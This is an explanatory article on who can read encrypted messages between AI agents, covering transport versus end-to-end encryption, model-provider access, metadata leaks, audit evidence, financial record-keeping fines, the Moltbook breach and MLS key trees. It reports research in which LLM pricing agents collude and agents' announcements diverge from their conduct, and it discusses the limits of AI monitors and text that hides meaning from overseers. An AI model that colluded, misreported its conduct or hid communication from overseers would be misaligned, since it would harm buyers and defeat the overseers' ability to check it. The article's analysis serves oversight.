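# Encrypted messages between AI agents and who should be able to read them

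## Who can read a message between two AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, decides what to do next and ordinary software does it, for example by sending a message, querying a database or placing an order. Agents also deal with one another. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), a design for controlling which agents may contact which, gives the example of Alice's calendar agent arranging a meeting with Bob's. *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026), a draft for the body that writes the internet's technical standards, describes a move from agents inside one organisation towards agents that represent different parties, such as a person and a business, two businesses, or a citizen and a public body. Their messages can hold prices, personal data, passwords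 and instructions. Thieves and competitors would like to read them, and so would auditors and regulators, whose job is to find mistakes and crimes.

For example, a hospital's AI purchasing agent may pay at most 90 euros each for pulse oximeters. It bargains through a broker with a supplier's agent that may not accept less than 80. Neither side knows the other's limit. Any price from 80 to 90 would suit both, so each side has a reason to hide its limit. If the supplier knew the hospital could pay 90, it would have little reason to accept 84.

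The hospital and the supplier are the principals, meaning the people or organisations for whom the agents act. An agent's operator is whoever runs it and controls its settings and the machine or account it runs on. Here each principal operates its own agent, though a small clinic might well have a contractor do this. The language model usually runs on the servers of a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The broker is an intermediary, a term that also covers the gateways, registries and hosting companies that carry messages between agents. An overseer is anyone who claims a right to check the messages: the operator, an outside auditor, or a regulator such as a competition authority that suspects several suppliers' agents of fixing prices.

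### Keys, hops and ends

Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a scrambled one, the ciphertext. Turning it back takes a key, which is in effect a very long secret number. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) compares a secret key to a password that only its owner should know. Who can read an encrypted message depends on who holds a key and on who handles the text before encryption and after decryption. With agents, who handles the text matters at least as much as who holds the keys.

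Transport encryption protects a message over one hop at a time. The usual tool is TLS, the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. The documentation of A2A, a common protocol for messages between agents, requires TLS for all production traffic. TLS stops someone who taps the line from reading the message, but the machine at the end of each hop can still read it. Chapman lists a gateway, a broker, a hosting provider, and the platform that runs either agent as such machines. Longer chains have more of them. In an example from *AgentCrypt* (2025), one agent requests a loan applicant's credit score from another through three intermediate agents, and all three see the score unless the sender also encrypts it.

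End-to-end encryption closes that gap. The sender's machine encrypts the message, only the recipient's machine has the key to decrypt it, and everyone in between passes along ciphertext. Under Knodel and colleagues' strict definition, nobody else may learn anything about the content, not even its first letter. Chapman's draft would add end-to-end encryption to A2A using Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an existing internet standard for encrypted groups.

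People use the term "end-to-end encryption" loosely. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) lists A2A among the protocols that support it, although A2A requires only TLS. The two are easy to confuse because they give messages the same protection when agents connect directly. In SAGA, for example, an agent gets another agent's address from a central registry and then connects to it directly over TLS, so the registry's owner can observe traffic patterns but never receives the messages. If messages pass through a broker, the broker can read them unless they are also encrypted end to end.

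A connection that looks direct may also pass through an intermediary. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, crawled the public registry of the Model Context Protocol, which links agents to tools, and found 1,424 distinct endpoints. Cloudflare stood in front of 42% of them, and Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together accounted for 75%. Where such a company ends the TLS connection on its customer's behalf, it can also read the message, even if the hospital has never heard of the company. Dangol treats the percentages as indicative because the registry is young and partly experimental.

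### One offer, from model to model

Suppose the hospital's agent is about to offer 84 euros.

Software on the hospital's server first assembles a prompt, the text the model will work from. The prompt contains the instructions (never pay more than 90), the bargaining so far and the supplier's latest message, all in plaintext. The server sends the prompt over TLS to the model provider, whose machines must decrypt it because, as Knodel and colleagues point out, a model given ciphertext could produce no useful answer. The model then writes the offer of 84, which the provider sends back over TLS to the hospital's server, where it is also in plaintext.

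Next the server sends the offer to the broker. Under transport encryption, the broker's machine decrypts the offer, works out where to send it, and encrypts it again for the next hop. The supplier's server decrypts it and puts it into a prompt with the supplier's floor of 80. That prompt goes to the supplier's model provider, whose machines decrypt it so the supplier's model can generate a reply.

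So the offer has existed as plaintext in five places: the hospital's server, the hospital's model provider, the broker, the supplier's server and the supplier's model provider. End-to-end encryption between the two servers removes only the broker from this list.

Fewer parties can read the limits than the offer. The 90 and the 80 are in the agents' prompts, so the broker doesn't receive either unless an agent reveals one in a message. But each limit does reach a model provider. If the hospital and the supplier use the same provider, that company's machines process both numbers, although neither the hospital nor the supplier is supposed to know both.

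Model providers also process the same messages repeatedly. In its account of how its coding agent Codex runs, OpenAI explains that every new turn of a conversation includes the earlier messages in the prompt. An agent built this way resends the opening offer and the instructions to its provider with each later turn.

An operator can keep messages from the model provider by running a model on its own hardware. Knodel and colleagues note that local models are smaller and less capable, but they have phones and laptops in mind, and a hospital with a server room has more computing power. They also discuss trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor that run known code on data the machine's owner cannot see. A model inside one would still work on plaintext, but the provider could not read it if the hardware worked as intended.

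### Who can read the offer

In a newer arrangement, the model provider encrypts messages between agents and is the only party able to decrypt them. OpenAI's Codex has worked this way since June 2026 for many of the instructions that a main agent passes to its subagents. *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* (2026) reports that the messages are decrypted on OpenAI's servers. A developer who opens the session history finds an unreadable string, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. Those agents all work for one developer. The arrangement is hypothetical between a hospital and a supplier, and in its simplest form both would have to use the same provider.

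The table assumes this last condition for its final column. Otherwise, it assumes each side runs its own agent on a rented model, without sealed hardware. "Yes" means plaintext reaches machines the party controls.

| Who | No encryption | Transport encryption | End-to-end encryption | Encryption by the model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (operator) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it controls its end | No, unless the provider supplies a copy |
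| Supplier (operator) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it controls its end | No, unless the provider supplies a copy |
| Hospital's model provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier's model provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (the same company) |
| Broker | Yes | Yes | Metadata only | Metadata only |
| Network eavesdropper | Yes | Metadata only | Metadata only | Metadata only |
| Regulator | By tapping the line, or from anyone above who has a copy | From an operator, a model provider or the broker | From an operator or a model provider | From the model provider |

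End-to-end encryption stops the broker from reading messages, but both operators still can. A hospital that adopts it can read every offer its agent makes or receives, so the encryption does not excuse the hospital from knowing what its own agent wrote. If the model provider encrypted the messages instead, the hospital would be paying for oximeters on the basis of offers it could not read. It would know the limit it had set and the price on the invoice, but not how its agent had arrived at that price.

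The condition "if it controls its end" in the table matters because decryption happens on the machine where the agent runs, and that machine may belong to somebody else. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) introduces dots as always-on agents, and each dot has its own computer. Who can read the messages of any agent like this depends on who administers its computer. If a vendor does, the vendor controls one end of the encrypted channel, and the customer sees only what the vendor's software displays.

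The model providers' rows never change because each agent's message is read by a model on another company's servers, and the operator's own software sends it the text. When two people exchange encrypted messages by phone, only they receive the text. The cryptography doesn't prevent an operator from passing a decrypted message to a model provider. Knodel and colleagues compare this to a letter that the recipient can decode and show to others, however carefully the sender encoded and delivered it. They advise messaging companies not to make unqualified claims of end-to-end encryption where a third party uses the content by default. By that standard, any claim that two agents on rented models have end-to-end encryption should disclose that the model providers receive the text.

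### What an outsider learns from ciphertext

Metadata is the information about a message other than its content. According to Dangol, anyone on the network can observe a message's endpoints, time, length and direction even when the encryption is perfect. An eavesdropper who sees the hospital's server exchange twenty short messages with a medical supplies broker and then stop might guess that a sale has just gone through.

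Such guesses can be accurate. Dangol's classifier identified the type of task from the metadata of real A2A traffic at six times the rate of chance, and it beat chance even when it saw only the opening of an exchange. In a live test, an adversary with only metadata started a competing action before the agents had finished theirs, and won nearly every contested round. The method failed on kinds of workflow absent from its training data. Dangol also found that ordinary traffic between the components of a company's own software is at least as easy to classify. The company itself watches that traffic, however, while messages between a hospital and a supplier cross networks owned by third parties.

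Metadata can be useful to researchers as well as thieves. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) used the trust relationships between 626 agents and the capabilities they declared to analyse them on a network whose relays could not read their messages.

The hop between an operator and its model provider leaks in a way of its own. Models commonly send their replies in small pieces as they generate them, and encryption hides what each piece contains but hardly disguises its size:

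size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C,

where C is a small constant. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, put 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on nothing but the sizes and timings of the encrypted replies. For 17 of the models the score was above 98% on a measure that combines how many target conversations a classifier finds with how few false alarms it raises. The authors then projected the result to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. For 17 models an eavesdropper could still pick out 5 to 20% of the target conversations without a false alarm.

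That is a serious leak of topics, but it doesn't reveal prices, because the attacker has to choose a subject in advance and train on it, and an offer of 84 euros is exactly as long as an offer of 89. The tests also used chat questions rather than bargaining between agents, and providers have since introduced initial countermeasures.

### Live, stored or on demand

A "yes" in the table can mean different kinds of access. A party may read messages live, keep a copy to read later, or hold nothing itself but have the right to demand disclosure from someone who does. Regulators usually have this last kind of access.

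Model providers' machines always process the plaintext live, but what the providers store depends on their policies. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that the company also deletes API data within 30 days by default, with exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing its usage policy. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider discards the text once it has answered. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI staff cannot review these customers' content, apart from images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material.

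In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' storage of conversations with its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gave the reason that some attacks show up only across many requests. By default no employee could read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system had flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. In September Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced that the data would instead be stored in cloud infrastructure under the customer's control. By late November enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable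 model use* (2026). OpenAI is testing a comparable scheme in which automated systems examine the content and OpenAI staff receive only the category and severity of an alert.

Such a scheme moves the stored copy to the hospital, while the provider still does the live processing. A regulator who wants the stored copy therefore has to ask the hospital instead of the provider. Under the older defaults, an investigator who arrived six weeks after the sale would probably find that both model providers had deleted the offer of 84 euros, and would depend on whatever the hospital, the supplier or the broker had chosen to keep.

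## Why operators, auditors and regulators want to read the messages

The hospital's purchasing agent has bought 500 pulse oximeters at 90 euros each. The price is within the agent's limit, the goods have arrived, and nothing in the accounts looks wrong. But the agent may have bargained badly or told the supplier's agent what its limit was, or the agents of several suppliers may have agreed not to go below 90 euros. The invoice would be identical in every case, so somebody has to know what the agents wrote to each other to tell the cases apart.

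### Finding the mistake

The hospital, as operator, mostly wants to read the messages to find out what to repair. Suppose the wards needed 50 oximeters. The hospital's main agent passed the job to a purchasing subagent, which placed the order with the supplier's agent, and 500 arrived. If the main agent's instruction was for 500, the subagent carried it out correctly and the hospital should look at the main agent's prompt. If the instruction was for 50, the subagent may have ordered the wrong number, or it may have ordered 50 and the supplier's agent took that to mean 50 boxes of ten. The delivery note shows 500 in every case. In the last case, the hospital would also want the message as evidence when settling who pays for the extra 450.

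Lawyers and economists know the general problem from human employees and contractors. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the economics of delegation and the common law of agency to software. Both deal with people who act for others, know things their principals don't, and have some discretion over how they act. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use, how often it must report back, and whether it may hand parts of the job to other agents. The user couldn't settle these questions by checking that the bank balance had reached $1 million, but the agent's messages to other agents would at least show what work it had handed on and with what instructions.

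### Leaks and overstepped authority

An auditor, whether from the hospital's own audit department or an outside firm, checks whether the agent kept to its rules. Some breaches hardly affect the result. If the agent put a patient's name in a message to the supplier, the price and the delivery would not change. If it revealed its limit of 90, the hospital would probably pay more, but a supplier that bargained hard might have got 90 without the leak.

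Operators may also want to read messages to check whether an agent has exceeded its authority. Suppose the hospital allows its agent to buy single batches but not to make long-term commitments. The agent could promise the supplier next year's business in return for a discount now. The accounts would show only the discount, and the hospital might not learn of the promise until the supplier tried to enforce it.

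An auditor could ask the agent what it did, but that is weak evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point out that the system under audit usually generates the evidence about itself, and that the agent, its provider or its host could alter it. They grade evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary it can withstand:

- Grade 0 is the agent's own account, which withstands nobody.
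- Grade 1 is a log that the provider controls. The agent cannot change it, but the provider can.
- Grade 2 is a record whose digital fingerprint an outside witness has confirmed, so that any later change is detectable.
- Grade 3 is a record made inside sealed hardware, which also guards against someone inventing it in the first place.

By this scale, an agent's summary of its bargaining ranks below the messages themselves, even when the messages come from an ordinary provider's log. Because these messages are between two companies, the supplier normally has a copy too. Its interests are opposed to the hospital's, so the two copies are unlikely to contain the same falsehood. Whether the hospital's auditor may see the supplier's copy depends on contracts and trade-secret law.

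### Agreements on price

A competition authority investigating oximeter prices has a harder job than the hospital because it has to show that the suppliers agreed on prices. In the United States and the European Union, rival sellers are not allowed to do this, but a seller can generally watch and follow a competitor's prices without breaking the law. Five suppliers that all charge 90 euros may have formed a cartel, or they may have the same costs. A message in which one supplier's agent proposes a minimum price of 90 euros and another accepts would come close to proving an agreement.

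*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested how messages between sellers affect their behavior. In a double auction, sellers post asking prices, buyers post bids, and trades take place where the two meet. Language models acted as sellers over 30 rounds, with and without a channel for messaging each other. Sellers with the channel tried to coordinate significantly more often. On average they asked for more than the competitive price, at which supply matches demand, and their asking prices grew more alike as the auction went on. Without the channel, sellers stopped pricing above the competitive level after the first ten rounds, although the models' written reasoning still showed some inclination to cooperate.

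Over the whole auction, the sellers in the cartel, who could send messages, earned less than the sellers who could not, though towards the end they were turning more of their higher asking prices into profit. An investigator who compared total profits would have suspected the wrong group. Comparing asking prices would have identified the right one, but would not have shown whether the sellers had agreed on anything. American law treats a price-fixing agreement between competitors as illegal even if it fails, so the messages would be more important evidence than the profits.

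But agents may be able to keep prices high without sending each other anything. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) repeats an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which two language models set prices for competing sellers. Each model receives its own prompt, chooses a price, sees how the market responded, and writes plans and insights for its next turn. The models cannot communicate, yet Fish and colleagues found that they could reach prices above the competitive level.

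*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses a similar set-up, with games of 1,000 periods that take two to three days to run. Each agent sees both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, along with its own sales and profits. The researchers count prices as converged once the sellers have stayed within 5% of the lowest price for 100 periods in a row.

Such agents send each other no messages, so a regulator would have none to read. The regulator could still read the agents' notes, because *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* requires each agent to justify its prices in writing and set out a plan for future prices. The sellers do not share these notes with each other. If both sets of notes contained a plan to keep the price high for as long as the rival did, the regulator would understand the market much better but would still not have found an agreement.

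All of these markets were simulated. When agents could not talk, prices came down in the auction but could stay high in the two-seller market. Messages are probably most useful to a regulator in markets where sellers need to talk in order to collude. Where a few sellers can watch one another's prices all day, they may collude without sending any messages.

### Bankers on WhatsApp

US financial regulators have long required firms to keep their employees' business messages, and since 2021 they have heavily fined many firms that didn't. These rules are the closest parallel to a demand for agents' messages.

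The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American brokerages, requires them under Rule 17a-4(b)(4) to keep every communication they send or receive that relates to their "business as such" (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations). They must keep these communications for at least three years, and for the first two in an easily accessible place. The phrase "business as such" has been in the rule since 1961, and the SEC has never defined it, according to the law firm Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026). The SEC did explain in 2001 that whether a firm must keep a message depends on its content and audience, not on whether it is on paper or electronic.

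The first case of the recent campaign came in December 2021, when JPMorgan's brokerage agreed to pay $125 million. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), employees had discussed securities business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020, and the firm had preserved none of it. The offenders included managing directors and other supervisors who were supposed to enforce the policy. During those years JPMorgan received SEC subpoenas in other investigations and often replied without searching its employees' own devices. JPMorgan acknowledged that the SEC's staff had received some evidence late and some not at all.

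The SEC (2022) then charged 16 more firms, including units of Barclays, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. The 16 agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion in total. By April 2026 the SEC (2026) counted 95 such actions and $2.3 billion in penalties. By the time FX News Group published *CFTC imposes $30M fine on Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives, had fined 27 institutions another $1.237 billion. The two agencies' penalties total at least $3.5 billion. Banking Dive reported that JPMorgan, Wells Fargo, Citi, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each paid $200 million between the two agencies, including $75 million to the CFTC.

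None of this banned encryption. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, but ordinary text messages and most personal email lack that protection, and JPMorgan's failure covered all three. FINRA's *Books and Records*, guidance from the brokerage industry's own regulator, applies the same duty to firms that let staff use outside messaging services. A firm could allow an encrypted app, provided it kept copies. Because the duty fell on the firm, the regulators did not need WhatsApp to weaken its encryption, a kind of change that police and intelligence agencies have sought from messaging services.

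The early settlements required firms to hire compliance consultants, who reviewed how each firm stored messages from personal devices and how it dealt with employees who broke the rules. According to Mondaq's *Reaching the Finish Line*, three firms that later paid the CFTC $500,000 each to settle had improved their policies, training, surveillance and communication technology. These procedural changes do not show that bankers stopped texting.

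The SEC has since turned against this campaign. Choe and Patrone (2026), in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, report that the last batch of settlements came in January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, and that the agency had brought no similar cases since. In March 2026, SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda told investment advisers that cases about missing messages alone were no longer a priority (Nicodemus, 2026). The following month, the SEC said that the 95 actions had identified no direct harm to investors and reflected a misinterpretation of the law. It now intends to narrow the record-keeping rules for brokerages and for investment advisers. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that both proposals were on the agency's agenda for October.

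The courts have been less lenient with firms. In February 2026, a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss a record-keeping charge against the brokerage Arete, whose representatives had allegedly used text messages to hide that they were soliciting investors. Arete argued that "business as such" was too vague to enforce. Choe and Patrone quote the judge as answering that, for now, "the rules say what they say". A month earlier, FINRA had fined another brokerage $750,000. In August, the Fifth Circuit's *Apex Clearing Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) left a 2024 settlement in place. Apex had wanted softer terms because firms that settled later had got them.

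It is hard to say whether the missing messages did any harm, since much of the evidence would be in them. In 2021 the SEC complained that investigators had asked for evidence and not received it, which JPMorgan admitted. In 2026 the SEC complains that the cases did nothing for investors. Both complaints may be right. The fund industry objects mainly to the size of the fines, which ICI's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026) calls vastly disproportionate. Choe and Patrone recount complaints from others in the industry that applying the rule to every text message was like requiring firms to preserve every hallway conversation.

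The hallway complaint has less force for software agents because their messages are written from the start, while traders talking in a corridor leave no written record unless someone makes them write one. An operator can set the sending software to save a copy of each message, without relying on employees to use the approved app. Choe and Patrone already list AI agents' communications with customers and investors among the records that financial firms must consider, although the SEC has withdrawn a 2023 proposal that might have expanded record-keeping in response to AI. Rule 17a-4 covers only brokerages, so it doesn't apply to the hospital. But a brokerage might have a duty to keep copies of its agents' messages and be unable to keep readable ones if only the model provider could decrypt them.

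### What reading can miss

An archive of messages is of limited use if it is too large for people to read. Messages between agents mattered to understanding the 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident over six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) put the total at more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all in six eight-hour days, three people would each have to read about eight a minute. For similar reasons, Kolt doubts that monitoring, a standard remedy for unreliable human agents, will work as well on software that operates at superhuman speed and scale.

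The obvious answer is to have another AI model do the reading. The trouble, as Ghanem and Al-Bander explain, is that models with the same foundations tend to miss the same things. They use a formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent auditors a panel of AI auditors is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of auditors on the panel and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0, ten auditors are worth ten. If ρ is 0.5, ten are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two.

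Ghanem and Al-Bander also model a conventional internal audit that uses a human team, a second agent of the same model family and the provider's logs. They calculate that this audit would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. The figure depends on assumed values, including that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's, so it illustrates the problem without measuring it. A reader model from a different company should help, because fewer of its mistakes would coincide with the agent's, but the hospital would then be sending its negotiations to one more model provider.

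A genuine record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification company's survey of 3,413 public addresses, which excluded 82 because they might have been read only in part. For 74 of those, the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could read. A digital fingerprint of the truncated data would pass every test for tampering, but it would be evidence only about the part before the cut. An auditor who receives every message that passed through the hospital's broker is in much the same position if the two agents also had another channel. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to carry a statement of whether the observation was complete, what it was drawn from and what it excludes.

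Agents may also write one thing and do another. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) sets out an experiment on this in which sellers in a simulated market announce how they will behave. It measures the mutual information I(a; s) between an announcement a and the seller's actual conduct s, which is zero if the announcement does not help predict the conduct. The paper's theory predicts zero when demand is large enough that sellers have no reason to collude, since announcements cost nothing. Language models may not follow the theory. The paper notes that human subjects have sustained collusion by talking to each other even where standard game theory rules it out, so agents' announcements could be more reliable than their incentives suggest.

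Readable text can also carry a meaning hidden from an overseer. Prices and payments are harder to disguise, so a regulator who finds one supplier's agent proposing a minimum price of 90 euros will want to know what the suppliers charged the following week.

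## How agents encrypt messages end to end

If the hospital's and the supplier's agents use A2A, the broker between them can read the offer of 84 euros, because A2A encrypts messages one hop at a time. The protocol's first stable version came out in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support it and that it is in production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile phones. Version 1.0 added signed agent cards, which let one agent check who published another's description of its skills and address. It did not add end-to-end encryption, which Chapman wants to provide.

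The usual way of deploying A2A widens the gap. For agents that outsiders can reach, A2A's documentation recommends API management, meaning a gateway that applies access rules, limits how many requests each caller can make and reports on usage. A gateway that inspects the contents of requests has to end the TLS connection first. That may suit the hospital if it runs the gateway, since it could then block messages containing a patient's name. End-to-end encryption would prevent any gateway, including the hospital's, from reading the messages.

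A2A messages also don't include the sender's identity or any proof of who wrote them. The receiving server checks the caller's credentials when the request arrives. If the hospital and the supplier later disagree about whether the order was for 50 oximeters or 500, each has only its own log as evidence.

### Private messages on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a social network for AI agents, with humans allowed only to watch. Agents could send each other private messages through the site. *Hacking Moltbook* reports that researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code it sent to every browser. Such a key is harmless if the database limits which rows each visitor may see. Moltbook's database had no such limits, so anyone with the key could read and change everything in it.

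Moltbook's database stored 4,060 private conversations between agents without encryption or access controls. In some, agents had shared OpenAI API keys, the passwords that programs use to run models at the account holder's expense. It also held 35,000 email addresses and login tokens for 1.5 million agents, which a stranger could use to take over those agents. Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook closed off the messages about two hours later and the last of the exposed tables by 01:00. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently, so it was probably not very hard to find.

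TLS could not have prevented this, since it protects messages on the way to a server and Moltbook's server stored them in plaintext. With end-to-end encryption, an intruder would have found only ciphertext for the 4,060 conversations, provided the agents had kept their keys elsewhere. It would not have protected the login tokens, so someone with a token could still have opened a new conversation in another agent's name. The recipient could have detected the impostor only if agents signed their messages with keys that Moltbook did not have.

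Some posts on Moltbook seemed to call for encryption of this kind. The Blaze quoted a thread that proposed messages "nobody (not the server, not even the humans)" could read. Ordinary end-to-end encryption keeps the server from reading messages, but an agent's operator can still read them.

The posts caused a good deal of alarm, and Fortune (2026) collected headlines about robot rebellion and secret languages. But it is doubtful that agents thought of any of this unprompted. According to Reason (2026), Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of dangers from advanced AI, linked two of the viral posts to people who were marketing messaging apps for AI. A third, which proposed private communication, may never have existed. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), as quoted in Complex, found that none of six viral phenomena from the site came from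 a clearly autonomous agent. Three were traced to accounts whose irregular posting times suggested human involvement, one showed a mixed pattern, and two had too short a history to classify.

Wiz also found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, and that anyone could post as an "agent" with a simple web request. So Moltbook is poor evidence that agents want secrecy from humans, but much better evidence that agents will put passwords in messages and that a platform that can read those messages may leak them.

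### How two agents agree on a key

Messaging Layer Security (MLS), which the internet's standards body published in 2023 as RFC 9420, lets a group of two or more members share keys without revealing them to the servers between them. MLS relies on key pairs. Anyone can use an agent's public key to encrypt data for it, and only the matching private key can decrypt that data.

The supplier's agent publishes key packages in advance. Each is a signed bundle that contains a fresh public key and names the key's owner. The hospital's agent can fetch one and start a conversation even if the supplier's agent is offline. Each key package can be used only once, so an attacker could take the whole supply and leave none for real customers. Chapman therefore requires servers to limit how fast anyone can collect them.

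The hospital's agent then creates a group with itself as the only member and adds the supplier's agent. It sends the supplier's agent a welcome message containing the secrets needed to compute the group's keys, encrypted with the public key from the package. The broker carries both the package and the welcome message, but it doesn't have the private key needed to decrypt the welcome message, so it can detect only that the two agents are now in contact.

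Every change to the group's membership begins a new epoch, a period with its own set of keys. A member can also begin one by replacing its own keys, which is called an update. Within an epoch, each sender derives a new key for every message and deletes it after use. This gives MLS forward secrecy, so somebody who steals the hospital's keys on Friday cannot use them to decrypt ciphertext recorded on Monday. Once the hospital's agent has made an update, a thief with a copy of its old keys cannot read later messages unless the thief still has access to the agent's machine.

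Forward secrecy probably protects agents less than it protects people. Each new prompt repeats the earlier messages, so the hospital's server keeps the transcript in plaintext. An intruder who gets into that server on Friday doesn't need Monday's deleted keys, because Monday's offers are in the transcript. People can set their chats to disappear after a day, but an agent in the middle of a two-week negotiation still needs the earlier messages, and the hospital's auditor would want them kept.

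### The key tree in a group of eight

Two agents could use a simpler protocol than MLS. MLS mainly helps in larger groups, where replacing a key would otherwise mean sending the new one to every member separately.

Suppose the oximeters come from abroad and eight agents have to coordinate the delivery. They act for the hospital (A), the supplier (B), the manufacturer (C), a warehouse (D), a carrier (E), an insurer (F), a bank (G) and an inspection firm (H). MLS arranges them in a tree:

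```
              ABCDEFGH
             /        \
         ABCD          EFGH
        /    \        /    \
      AB      CD    EF      GH
     /  \    /  \  /  \    /  \
    A    B  C   D  E   F  G    H
```

Each agent at the bottom has a key pair, and so does each junction above. An agent has only the private keys on its own path to the top. The hospital's agent has the private keys for A, AB, ABCD and the top. It doesn't have the private key for CD, which the manufacturer's and the warehouse's agents share. All eight agents have every public key, so any of them can encrypt something to CD.

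Now the hospital suspects that somebody has copied its agent's keys and has the agent replace them. The agent makes a new key pair for itself and picks a random secret for the junction AB. It puts that secret through a one-way function to get one for ABCD, and repeats the step to get one for the top:

s(AB) → s(ABCD) → s(top).

Each secret produces the new key pair for its junction. Anyone who has a secret can compute the ones to its right, but nobody can work backwards. The hospital's agent then sends out three encrypted values:

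- It encrypts s(AB) to the supplier's agent, which computes the other two secrets from it.
- It encrypts s(ABCD) to the public key of CD. The manufacturer's and the warehouse's agents can both open it, and each computes s(top).
- It encrypts s(top) to the public key of EFGH, which the remaining four agents can open.

All eight agents now have s(top), and they combine it with a secret from the previous epoch to get the new group keys. A thief who has only the hospital agent's old keys cannot decrypt any of the three values.

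The update touched three levels above the hospital's agent because eight members fill a tree of that height:

log₂(8) = 3.

Without the tree, the agent would have had to encrypt a new secret seven times. The difference is modest here but grows quickly with the size of the group. In a group of 1,024, an update takes 10 encryptions with the tree instead of 1,023. In a group of two, it takes one encryption with or without the tree, so a hospital that bargains with a single supplier gains nothing from using it.

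After the goods arrive, the group no longer needs the inspection firm. The firm's agent knows the private keys for GH, EFGH and the top, so whoever removes it must also clear the keys from those junctions. If the hospital's agent does this, it then sends a new set of secrets along its own path as before. It can't encrypt s(top) to EFGH any more, because that junction has no key, so it encrypts the secret once to EF and once to the bank's agent. That makes four encryptions instead of three. The inspection firm's agent can't decrypt any of them, so it can't read anything from the new epoch.

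Later updates from members in that half of the tree fill the gaps again. If many members leave and few of those who stay replace their keys, the number of encryptions needed can climb back towards one per member, so the log₂(n) figure holds only when the tree has few gaps. Removal protects only later messages. The inspection firm keeps every message its agent decrypted while it was a member, including any price sent to the whole group when only the bank needed it.

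Each change to the group has to reach every member. An agent that adds a member must send the change to all the existing members, and Chapman points out that any agent that misses it stays in the old epoch and cannot decrypt later messages. The draft has no way to repair a change that reaches only some members, so the group has to drop the session and start again. The draft does let a group choose one member who alone can add or remove others. A group could admit an auditor's agent like any other member.

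### Chapman's draft for A2A

Chapman's draft covers two things that MLS does not settle: how an agent proves whom it belongs to, and what a message between two businesses should contain. It also sets out how to carry the encrypted content inside A2A messages. The latest version, draft-chapman-a2a-mls-03, is dated 1 August 2026 and expires on 2 February 2027 unless Chapman renews it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) lists it as an individual draft, meaning one person wrote and submitted it and no working group has adopted it.

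Under the draft, an agent's name is its public signing key, written as a string of characters. Anyone who has the name can check the agent's signatures without looking anything up, even after the company behind the agent has closed. The agent must also use this key to sign in MLS. Chapman considers this requirement essential. Without it, an attacker could publish a key package that paired the supplier's name with the attacker's own key, and the hospital's agent would have no cryptographic reason to suspect it.

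The name proves only that its holder controls a key. The hospital can be confident it is dealing with the supplier if it got the name from a signed contract, but if the name came from a stranger's website, the hospital knows only that it is still dealing with the same stranger. Using one key for both jobs also makes losing it more harmful, because a thief could both join groups as the supplier's agent and sign offers. Chapman accepts that risk in order to make impersonation harder.

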